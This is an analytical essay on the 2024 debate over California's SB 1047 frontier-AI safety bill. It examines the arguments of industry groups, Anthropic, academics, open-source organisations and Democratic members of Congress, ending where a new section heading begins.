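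The coalition's letters help explain how such groups joined the opposition. CalChamber (2024) sent a joint letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March. A second letter, sent to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 8 May, opened in almost the same words, although Wiener had amended the bill in between. Ronak Daylami, a CalChamber lobbyist, signed it for all ten groups, including SIIA (2024), a software trade group. When CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on 6 September, Daylami signed for 14 groups. Eight of them had also been on the May letter, including the land title association.

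An association could evidently join without writing its own letter. CalChamber also framed the issue broadly enough to interest businesses that had little to do with AI. It warned that the bill would hurt every industry hoping to use AI to become more efficient, and that it would hold companies responsible for what other people did with their products. Many businesses would dislike that second idea even if they didn't care about frontier models. The growth from nine opponents to 19 reflects CalChamber's reach among California businesses more than alarm over AI among title companies.

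The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce also signed the September letter, so its August listing as a supporter was almost certainly a mistake.

### Liability for what others do with a model

CalChamber asked Newsom to imagine a law that required the designer of a powerful engine to guarantee that nobody would ever use it in a dangerous car, and made the designer automatically liable for any harm, even if the engine had no defect. By this analogy, a stranger could train a released AI model on data about chemical or biological weapons, and the original developer might be held responsible for the result years later.

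The comparison exaggerated what the final bill required. Developers had to take reasonable care, not guarantee safety, and they weren't automatically liable. CalChamber asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer couldn't rule out a catastrophe. Under ordinary negligence law it could, because reasonable care doesn't require removing every risk. But CalChamber's concern about uncertainty was fair, because AI developers had few settled practices for a court to use as a standard.

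Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, gave a better answer in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, it wrote, no court would blame the manufacturer, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to stop it. An AI developer, by contrast, can train a model to refuse. This answer is weaker for open-weight models, since other people can retrain them to comply.

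The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that existing law already covered the worst cases. Federal law makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks, but those laws punish the attacker, while SB 1047 was meant to make developers take precautions beforehand. The firm also argued that existing law rarely held software developers liable, because their contracts with users often prevented negligence claims for purely economic loss. This point arguably helped the bill's supporters, since people killed in an attack would have no contract with the developer and their deaths would not be an economic loss.

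Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice thought the industry was unused to being responsible for its products. "Liability is alien to tech," he said in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

### Would the bill have hurt startups?

Andreessen Horowitz had a large stake in the outcome, with more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers. On 2 August it replied to a letter from Wiener, who had accused the firm of fearmongering. The bill's $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of training a single model. The firm called the threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than that to train their models, but money raised from investors may pay for several models, as well as staff and offices.

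Andreessen Horowitz also warned that the rule on fine-tuning would soon catch many startups. It noted that three existing models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, had already used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The comparison was wrong because those figures were for the models' original training, while the rule concerned that much additional training on a model the bill already covered. The August amendments further protected small companies by adding a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning.

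Andreessen Horowitz's best evidence about the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations was an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the largest models would go from a tenth of the threshold to above it in about 20 months. The firm compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s whose limits on supercomputers would now cover smartphones. But SB 1047 also had a cost test, so as computing became cheaper, a startup could pass the computing threshold and still be exempt because it had spent less than $100 million.

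The National Venture Capital Association made a similar appeal on behalf of startups. NVCA (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August that more than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised money since 2020. Few of them could have afforded to spend $100 million training one model, so most would have had no direct duties under the bill.

Startups could still have suffered indirectly. If large developers stopped releasing their models, or a court ordered a developer to shut one down, businesses that depended on those models would lose access. This was a more serious objection than the claim that the bill would regulate ordinary startups, though neither side had good evidence of how often it would happen. Chamber of Progress (2024) also thought that lighter rules for versions of existing models would favour the companies that made the originals. But those rules would also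 have helped startups, since many build on other companies' models.

Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, circulated a letter signed by more than 130 founders. According to The Markup, the letter warned that "vague language" could "kill California tech", and that developers might go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Wiener disputed this. The bill at that stage made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, but an honest mistake was not perjury. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgements about risk. The founders' fear had some basis when they signed, but the August amendments removed the criminal penalty, which should have settled the matter.

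### Whether California should wait for Congress

CalChamber and OpenAI argued that separate state laws would leave developers with conflicting rules. SIIA pointed out in its letter that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was already working on tests and safety guidelines for large models. In June, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Kristian Stout, a policy researcher, had led a letter from policy institutes arguing that the bill would make California an outlier and asking Wiener to change it substantially or withdraw it (Chilson and Stout, 2024).

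OpenAI relied on this argument most heavily. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) wrote that federal agencies with the right expertise should handle risks from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It argued that everyone would be less prepared if states competed for the same few experts. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, endorsed several federal bills, including one to give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing. He saw a role for states in dealing with biased hiring tools and deepfakes, and in building data centres and power plants. He also warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

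Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would oversee them, but he objected to a state doing this work. He didn't identify a badly designed requirement or suggest how to improve one.

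The better reply was that Congress might do nothing. Wiener told startup founders that he had no confidence in federal action, and noted that the Republican Party had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Anthropic agreed that federal rules would be best in theory but doubted that Congress would pass them in time. CalChamber answered that California could wait for the presidential election and still act the following year. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, the next year, so CalChamber was right that the state could still legislate after a veto.

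Andreessen Horowitz called SB 1047 unconstitutional. The US Constitution limits state laws that burden interstate commerce far more than they benefit the state, and the firm thought California would gain almost nothing from the bill. It also objected that the bill did not require a developer to have any connection with California. No court ruled on these objections, but one could have read the bill as applying only to developers with a connection to the state. That reading would have answered the second objection and weakened the first, because it would have reduced the bill's burden on commerce elsewhere.

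### Regulating the technology or its uses

Opponents across the industry wanted California to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models. Chamber of Progress complained in March that the bill pursued developers instead of "problematic users, or even problematic applications". It called the dangers the bill was meant to prevent imaginary. Regulating uses works well for a biased hiring tool, since an employer can stop using it and compensate the people it harmed. It is less convincing for a weapon that could kill thousands, because punishing the user afterwards would be too late.

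CalChamber objected that size is a poor measure of danger, because the bill would cover a large, harmless model but leave out a small, dangerous one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection partly agreed in June. Its staff thought a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day cause critical harm, and that models ten times larger might be harmless. They proposed letting regulators update the computing threshold from 2027.

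Opponents never fully reconciled this objection with their concern for startups. Extending the bill to smaller models would have covered more of the dangerous ones, but also more small companies. Choosing which models to cover by their abilities instead of their size would have been more accurate, but developers would have had to test every model to find out whether the law applied. Computing power was a crude measure, but developers could estimate it before training began.

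CalChamber also claimed that the definition of critical harm covered automated phishing campaigns, but a phishing campaign would normally do far too little damage to meet that definition.

On 27 August, the day before the Assembly vote, eight organisations "from across the ideological spectrum" asked Newsom to veto the bill. Their letter appears in *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The other signatories were Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, the startup advocacy group Engine, the online business association NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. In *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), Chamber of Progress describes itself as centre-left and says its corporate partners have no vote on its positions. The signatories crossed party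 lines, but most represented businesses, and none was a union or civil-rights group.

The eight groups called mass-casualty harms from AI "theoretical" and said nobody had yet misused a model to cause one. Wiener's office had already conceded this about existing models, but the bill targeted future ones. The groups also cited research finding that language models cannot learn new skills independently. That is some evidence against a model becoming dangerous on its own, but it is little evidence on whether a person could use one to help make a weapon.

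Their more practical complaints were stronger. They objected that the bill measured training costs by the "average market price" of cloud computing, although large customers often negotiate private discounts. They also pointed out that CalCompute, the one part of the bill Chamber of Progress had liked, might now never be built.

### Meta, Google and Microsoft

Meta released its Llama models for anyone to download, so it had more reason than most developers to worry about other people modifying them. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would impose "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman also argued that the tests the bill required had no established benchmarks. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) quotes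 his claim that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe".

Wiener replied, correctly, that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-source releases, but he didn't answer Sherman's point about benchmarks. The bill's supporters could say that the law would give developers a reason to create better tests, though Sherman could reasonably ask how a company was supposed to comply in the meantime.

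Google told legislators that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. A report published by ThePrint attributes a similar remark to Meta. The Markup quotes Google directly, so its account is probably more reliable, though both companies may have made the point.

Microsoft's position is less clear. The Markup groups it with the technology giants that opposed the bill and says it sent lawmakers a lengthy letter, but quotes no objection from that letter. Microsoft's reasons may have differed from Google's and Meta's. The Markup reports that all three companies said little in their letters about the bill's protections for whistleblowers. Publicly opposing those protections would have been awkward while former OpenAI employees were accusing the company of silencing people.

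### How Anthropic came round to the bill

In its July letter, Anthropic took the position "support if amended". It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core": a published safety plan, honesty about that plan, and an incentive to make it work. It wanted the state to hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes instead of judging their precautions in advance. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous in places when the company first applied it to a product. It argued that state officials with no experience of building frontier models might do worse and could lock the industry into bad practices.

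Anthropic also asked Wiener to remove the rules on uniform prices for computing and AI models, which it considered unrelated to catastrophic risk. It expected a narrower bill to win more supporters, but without these rules the bill might have lost some of the allies that Economic Security California Action's provisions had attracted.

Wiener proposed major amendments in August in response to Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the final bill.

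| Anthropic's request in July | Result |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met in part: another state agency took over some of its powers |
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Met in part: the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when judging reasonable care | Met |
| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Met |
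| Make companies publish a redacted safety plan | Met |
| Cover fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Met in part: the bill used $10 million and a computing threshold |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not met |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | Not met |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not met |

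On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. He thought the remaining burdens were manageable and warned that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years. But he said the company was "not certain" of its overall judgement, and he didn't ask Newsom to sign.

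Anthropic's letter was weaker than an endorsement, though much more favourable than anything from OpenAI, Google or Meta. Anthropic would have found compliance easier because it already had a safety policy similar to what the bill required, but this can't fully explain its position, since OpenAI and Google had such policies too. Anthropic seems to have differed from OpenAI mainly in expecting serious danger sooner and expecting less from Congress.

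Amodei also criticised the bill's supporters. He thought that until very late they had underestimated the harm unnecessary rules could do, and that this partly explained the scale of the opposition. The changes partly won over Anthropic, but CalChamber still opposed the bill. Its *Floor Alert*, an appeal to legislators before the Assembly vote, acknowledged the changes on perjury and the timing of training but called the bill "broken at its core".

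### Musk and the AI companies' employees

On 26 August, Elon Musk wrote on X that the bill was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" it. This was consistent with his earlier views, since he had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause. His company xAI was developing large models and might have had to comply with the bill, which weakens any suspicion that he supported it to slow down OpenAI.

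The more than 110 current and former AI company employees whose warning the artists cited also backed the bill in September, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter in Support of California AI*. They were a small fraction of the industry's workforce, so their letter doesn't show what most employees thought. But it does show that some people who knew the technology well took its dangers seriously. Those still working at companies that opposed the bill took some risk by signing.

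Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team, had already supported the bill in The Markup. He doubted that a company racing to release powerful models would follow its own safety procedures. He alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the required approval, and he believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it. But the bill almost certainly would not have covered 2022 models, which were too small, so his example is better evidence of a general problem than of the bill's likely effect.

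### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Anthropic gave clearer support to Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, saying it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2025). It still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but thought AI was advancing too quickly to wait for them. The state Senate had already passed an earlier version of the bill 37–0, according to the California Assembly.

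## How did academics and open-source developers divide?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, while Yann LeCun opposed it. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Other academics also split, and argued mostly about whether the bill would stop companies from releasing open-weight models, which much university research depends on.

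### The professors who supported the bill

On 7 August, Hinton and Bengio wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, signed with them, as did Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded the free-licensing organisation Creative Commons. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". They pointed out that developers would assess their own risks and need no licence. The four admitted that the nature and timing of the dangers were uncertain, but thought some could emerge within years rather than decades.

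The letter's signers relied partly on their own standing, describing themselves as among the experts who understood these systems best. Senator Scott Wiener's office also emphasized their credentials, calling Hinton and Bengio the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Their support shows that fear of an AI catastrophe was not a fringe view, but LeCun was also eminent and disagreed. The letter's better argument was that large developers had already promised to take many of the bill's precautions, so a law would add little burden if they meant to keep those promises.

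Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting the abilities of language models, also backed the bill. He argued in *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open reply to the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, that developers had to take reasonable precautions against a short list of very serious harms, but didn't have to predict every use of a model. His position suggests that people could support the bill without being especially impressed by existing models.

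By the day of the veto, the bill's three sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers among its supporters.

### The professors who opposed it

In *'The Godmother of AI'* (2024), published in Fortune on 6 August, Li argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, "shackle open-source development" and cripple academic research. She also complained that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Opponents in Congress soon cited the article.

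Her strongest point was about universities. Few could afford to train a frontier model, so their students and researchers studied the models that companies released. If companies released fewer, academics would have fewer to study, even though the bill placed no duties on them.

Li also feared that the bill would cover universities if governments gave them enough money for AI. This was unlikely. She described the bill as covering models that exceeded its threshold for either computing power or cost, but a model had to exceed both, so a university would have had to spend more than $100 million training one model. The final text also applied only to individuals and nongovernmental organisations, which arguably excluded the University of California, though not Stanford.

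Andrew Ng, founder of the research group Google Brain, told Fortune (2024) in July that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but SB 1047 was not. He preferred rules for particular harms, such as deepfake pornography. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI.

Researchers also organised statements against the bill. By 9 August, faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses had signed one, along with postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber (2024) publicised the statement but did not say how many people had signed. The signatories called forecasting AI risk and assessing dangerous "capabilities" unscientific, and thought the bill's exceptions for open-weight models were inadequate.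 Researchers at Caltech published a separate open letter against the bill.

A third letter came from Berkeley after the bill had passed. In *Open Letter*, Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it was not grounded in evidence and would stifle open-source development and investment. The letter had 228 signatures by 16 September, including at least four duplicates. Only about 20 signatories gave a university affiliation, eight of them at the University of California. Most of the others were founders, investors or employees of technology companies, so the letter is better evidence of opinion among startups than among academics.

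### Did the bill require a kill switch in open models?

Li wrote that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch", and that people would hesitate to build on downloaded software if someone might delete it. This was wrong, because the text that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to be able to shut down only copies "controlled by a developer", not copies that other people had downloaded.

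The day after her article appeared, TIME reported that the version of the bill then before the legislature already exempted developers once a model had left their control, so the August amendments don't explain her mistake. Her complaint would have been a fairer criticism of an earlier draft, since the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the limit to models "controlled by the developer" as an amendment that addressed open-source developers' concerns.

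Others were also slow to keep up with the bill's changing text. On 9 August, CalChamber still told its readers that developers had to make a "positive safety determination" before training. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a marked-up draft from the spring, had replaced that term with "limited duty exemption", and the Assembly privacy committee had removed the exemption in June.

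Li's worry had a little support in one clause, which required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which some customers trained or ran models. A large business running an open model in the cloud could have lost its service. But the rule applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, which no student or small startup would need, and it didn't require anyone to delete the model.

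### Would companies have stopped releasing open-weight models?

No open model available at the time was large enough to fall under the bill. But training Meta's largest Llama model had already taken about a third of the bill's threshold for computing power, so a later Llama model could easily have crossed it.

*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the campaign's website, assured developers that they could release any covered model openly if they tested it and reasonably concluded that it had no highly hazardous abilities. The bill's final text was slightly more permissive and allowed a model to have dangerous abilities as long as the remaining risk was not unreasonable. But it also required developers to consider what others might do to the model, including removing its safeguards.

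Under this rule, it might have been lawful for a developer to sell access to a model but not to publish its weights. Suppose a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the developer trained it to refuse. The developer could watch for misuse and cut people off if it kept the model on its own servers, but once it published the weights, other people could train the model to stop refusing, and the developer could not take it back.

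Bengio (2024) more or less accepted this when he answered Li in Fortune on 15 August. He called himself a lifelong supporter of open source, but did not think it good in all circumstances. His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child pornography, against the developer's terms of use. He wrote that complying with SB 1047 would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than existing ones.

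Lessig was more optimistic, arguing that the bill would make open models safer and therefore more popular, because developers who built on them would be less likely to cause harm or face liability for it. That could well be true of models that passed the tests, but his argument did not cover models that companies decided not to release.

A coalition letter opposing an earlier version of the bill, published by the R Street Institute, called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". This assumed that future open models would fail the bill's test, or that companies would be too afraid of liability to release them, and nobody knew whether either would happen. The bill didn't ban open-weight models, but it could have stopped the release of some very capable ones, which was one of its supporters' aims.

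The final text also contained what looks like a drafting error. It kept the original developer responsible for certain modified copies of a model, defined partly by the cost of fine-tuning. Read literally, the definition included only copies that had cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, which left out the cheap fine-tuning that worried both sides. The legislature almost certainly meant the opposite, since other clauses required developers to test for what such modifications could do. But a company deciding whether to release a model could reasonably have wanted the definition fixed.

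### What open-source organisations asked for

On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener to ask for major changes to the bill. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit that trains open models, and Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing them. They praised CalCompute but thought the bill as written would directly harm researchers and small businesses that relied on open-source technology.

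They objected that "reasonable assurance" was open-ended, since the bill's only explanation was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". They thought the definition of an open-source model was too narrow, because many developers release models with legal or technical restrictions. They also worried that the Frontier Model Division would have too much freedom to decide which models the bill covered from 2027, and that cheaper computing would bring startups and universities under the bill.

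The August amendments met some of these objections by softening the standard and abolishing the Division. The final text's main list of definitions did not include open-source models, but the bill reserved a seat for the open-source community on the nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have to approve changes to the computing thresholds. The three organisations' deeper complaint remained, because developers would still have to consider what others might do with their models.

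The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched with more than 50 other organisations, had raised similar concerns in May. After the bill passed, it supported a veto, which it thought would allow a better balance between safety and innovation. It said it supported thoughtful regulation but feared that burdens on open-source developers would make startups more dependent on proprietary models. Its founding members included the University of California, Berkeley, where Russell taught, so an institution's membership is a poor guide to its researchers' views.

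The table below shows the bill's main duty when each of them commented. Most of the academic argument came before the August amendments.

| Who | Date in 2024 | Main duty at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance, first objections | May | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities |
| Ng | 15 July | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Li | 6 August | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | 7 August | "Reasonable assurance" |
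| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | 8 August | "Reasonable assurance" |
| University of California researchers | By 9 August | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Bengio's reply to Li | 15 August | "Reasonable assurance", with amendments about to follow |
| Stoica and colleagues | By 16 September | "Reasonable care" |
| AI Alliance, call for a veto | After the bill passed | "Reasonable care" |

### Is safety a property of a model?

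Mozilla and its co-signers compared an AI model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a more careful version of this argument in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that whether an AI system is safe depends on who uses it, what they use it for, and what defences exist around it, so nobody can determine its safety by examining the model alone.

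Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was phishing. A phishing email may be an ordinary request to open a link before a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse a lot of normal office work. They concluded that the main defences should lie outside the model, for example in email filters, and that a model's danger should be measured by how much it adds to what people can already do.

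This was a serious objection to a bill that required developers to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, later drew on the objection, which also appealed to people who wanted lawmakers to look at how companies and governments actually use AI.

SB 1047 did take some account of context, though. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's measure, and it let developers consider safeguards when testing. Phishing is also a favourable example for their argument, because its ingredients are so ordinary. Detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous has far fewer innocent uses, and a model that provides it adds to the danger even if good defences exist elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model is also the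 last party able to keep it from becoming available to everyone. The argument is a good reason to supplement model testing, but a weaker reason to drop it.

### Who had an interest in the outcome?

Li had cofounded a startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million according to Fortune's report on the veto (2024). TIME put its value at $1 billion and listed Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's fiercest opponents, among its investors. Fortune should have mentioned the company in the short biography beside her August article. The bill was unlikely to cover World Labs soon, since training a single covered model would have used more than 40% of the money it had raised, but Andreessen Horowitz had a clear stake in the debate.

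Other opponents had financial interests too. LeCun signed the September letter as a New York University professor, without mentioning his job at Meta. Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia signed as Berkeley professors, but they had cofounded Databricks, a software company that released an open-weight model in March 2024. Ng ran an AI investment fund and sat on Amazon's board. Hugging Face's business depended on people sharing models.

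Supporters also had ties, though fewer were commercial. Russell directed the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre at Berkeley, and disclosed this when he signed the August letter. Lessig was representing former OpenAI employees without charge, and the letter strongly endorsed the bill's whistleblower protection. Marcus was about to publish a book calling for tougher AI regulation. Fortune disclosed beneath Bengio's article that Wiener's office had helped arrange it.

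These interests are a good reason to check what each person claimed, but they don't show that anyone was insincere. People often choose their work because of what they already believe. Russell presumably runs a safety centre because he thinks AI is dangerous, and LeCun had long favoured open research. An interest doesn't make an argument wrong either. Li's claim about the kill switch fails because of the bill's wording, and her founding a company doesn't weaken her point that universities depend on open models. After the veto, Newsom chose her to help lead a group advising the state on AI rules, as Senator Scott Wiener's office later noted.

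## Why did Democratic members of Congress oppose the bill?

On 7 August 2024, the day after Li's article appeared, Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener, a fellow Democrat, and urged the legislature to set SB 1047 aside for further study. Lofgren represented San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which handles AI legislation. Over the next 12 days, she and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom, also a Democrat, to veto the bill, Nancy Pelosi issued a statement against it, and Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo appealed to the speaker of the state Assembly.

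### Lofgren's letter to Wiener

In her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was not developed enough to support the bill. She said developers had no standard tests for determining with confidence whether a model could cause critical harm, yet the bill would make them liable if they got it wrong. She also claimed that companies would have to follow guidance from industry and NIST that did not yet exist.

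When the claim came up again in a later letter, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice disputed it in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi wrote that the bill did not make NIST's guidance compulsory and that NIST had published some guidance in July. That guidance was still a draft, so Lofgren was right that the official standards were unfinished. Gandhi also pointed to the leading developers' promises to the White House, but a company can promise to try its best with immature tests and still not want a court to judge the results.

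Lofgren's second objection was that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. "Existential" was the wrong word, since what the bill called critical harm could fall far short of human extinction. But she was right that the bill did little about the harms she listed.

She also feared that developers would stop releasing open-weight models, and she repeated Li's mistake about kill switches. Her best evidence was a July report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government to monitor open models for now instead of restricting them. That advice suited the models of the time but was less relevant to the larger ones the bill was written for.

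Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate in another state or withhold their models from California, as Meta had recently withheld some from Europe. Companies could have withheld models, but moving would have achieved little if the bill applied, as its supporters believed, to any company that did business in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

She did support CalCompute and the protections for whistleblowers.

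### The eight Democrats' letter to Newsom

Lofgren, Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that the bill created risks for the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit". They repeated most of Lofgren's objections and added, on privacy, that developers could hardly guarantee how people would use a model without intruding on those people's rights.

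The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify some of their customers. It would not have required developers to monitor everyone who used their models, but a company worried about liability might well have monitored its customers more closely.

Khanna had already issued his own statement. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), he wanted laws to protect workers and deal with misinformation, deepfakes and growing wealth inequality, and he appreciated the aim of SB 1047 but thought it would be ineffective as written.

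The eight members wrote just before the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the August amendments, so they were criticising the unamended bill. Lofgren and Eshoo commented again four days later, when they had the amended version.

### Pelosi's statement and the letter to the speaker

Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress as Wiener did in the state Senate, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". She wanted California to lead on AI in a way that protected consumers, data and intellectual property, and thought SB 1047 would do more harm than good (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*). She cited Li's article and the eight members' letter, so her statement added political standing to the opposition more than new arguments.

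On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Assembly speaker. They credited Wiener with "great improvements", especially the new duty to report publicly on safety, but still asked the legislature to reject the bill. They thought the country should prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. Such controls would be valuable whether or not SB 1047 became law, but they would not prevent cyberattacks, which the bill also covered and which require no laboratory.

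The two also argued that a state law could not contain open models, since someone could release a modified copy outside California and Californians could download it. This is true of copies made by third parties, but it applies less to the original model, because nearly all of the few companies able to train a covered model did business in California.

Their main new argument was that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate AI. Lofgren and Eshoo recalled that they had defended California's privacy laws, and its special powers over air pollution, against attempts in Congress to override them. They wrote that the national interest was larger in AI, because the United States could lose its lead over China and only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries. The point about negotiation is sound. The contrast with privacy is weaker, since California's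 privacy laws also bind companies that operate nationwide.

### Whose arguments were these?

The table sorts the members' reasons by the critics they most resembled.

| Reason | Letters | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and standards are immature | 7, 15 and 19 August | Industry, especially Meta |
| The bill neglects present harms | 7, 15 and 19 August | Ethics-aligned critics |
| Developers will stop releasing open models | 7, 15 and 19 August | Industry and open-source organisations |
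| Companies will leave or withhold models | 7, 15 and 19 August | Industry |
| The federal government should act instead | 15 and 19 August | Industry, especially OpenAI |
| Controlling users threatens their privacy | 15 August | Ethics-aligned critics |
| The rules could entrench the largest companies | 19 August | Both |

Most of the members' reasons were closer to industry's, and business groups soon adopted the rest. On 9 August, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) applauded Lofgren and complained, in nearly her words, that the bill stressed hypothetical risks and neglected misinformation. An opponent could make this complaint without supporting any law against misinformation, so it is little evidence of a business group's concern for present harms.

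Lofgren's first letter and the letter to Rivas cited no civil-rights or privacy organisation. In the first, she relied on the federal report, a Google research post, a news article and a paper by Sayash Kapoor (one of the two Princeton critics of model testing) and his colleagues. In the second, she and Eshoo drew on researchers closer to AI ethics, citing a paper on AI safety by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe and claiming that testimony by the linguist Emily Bender contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. Bender could not have been commenting on SB 1047, because she testified to Lofgren's committee in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced it. Citing these researchers' work does not show that they supported the members' position.

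Gandhi conceded that SB 1047 did not deal with deepfakes or misinformation, but he rejected the idea that one must choose between addressing present and future harms. He wrote that Encode Justice was working on both, including on pornographic deepfakes and civil liberties. He also accused the members of repeating the arguments of companies that resisted regulation.

### A rare step for members of Congress

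Members of Congress have no vote on state bills and usually leave them to state legislators. Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely wrote to the legislature but had done so because the bill was moving faster than she expected. Grande (2024), in *House Rep. Wants Calif. To Pump Brakes On AI Safety Bill*, called her letter a "rare step". The eight members described their own letter as "somewhat unusual", according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

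Their timing was even odder, because they asked Newsom to veto the bill before the Assembly had voted on it. He generally doesn't comment on pending legislation, so they could not expect a quick answer. But by making their request public, they also let Assembly Democrats know that prominent members of their own party wanted the bill to fail.

Gandhi reminded the members that Congress can override a state law by passing a federal one. But Democrats were in the minority in the House in 2024 and could not pass one on their own, so writing to Newsom was much easier.

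The letters gave industry a group of Democrats to quote, which it had lacked. CalChamber publicised Lofgren's letter two days after she sent it. Eight mostly business organisations quoted the members' warning about privacy when they asked for a veto on 27 August (NetChoice, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom*, 2024). Two days later CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, named Pelosi and the eight members in its statement against the bill.

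The Democratic members' effect on Newsom is harder to judge. Roll Call counted them among the critics who "helped torpedo" the bill, but Newsom never said they had persuaded him.

### The split with state Democrats

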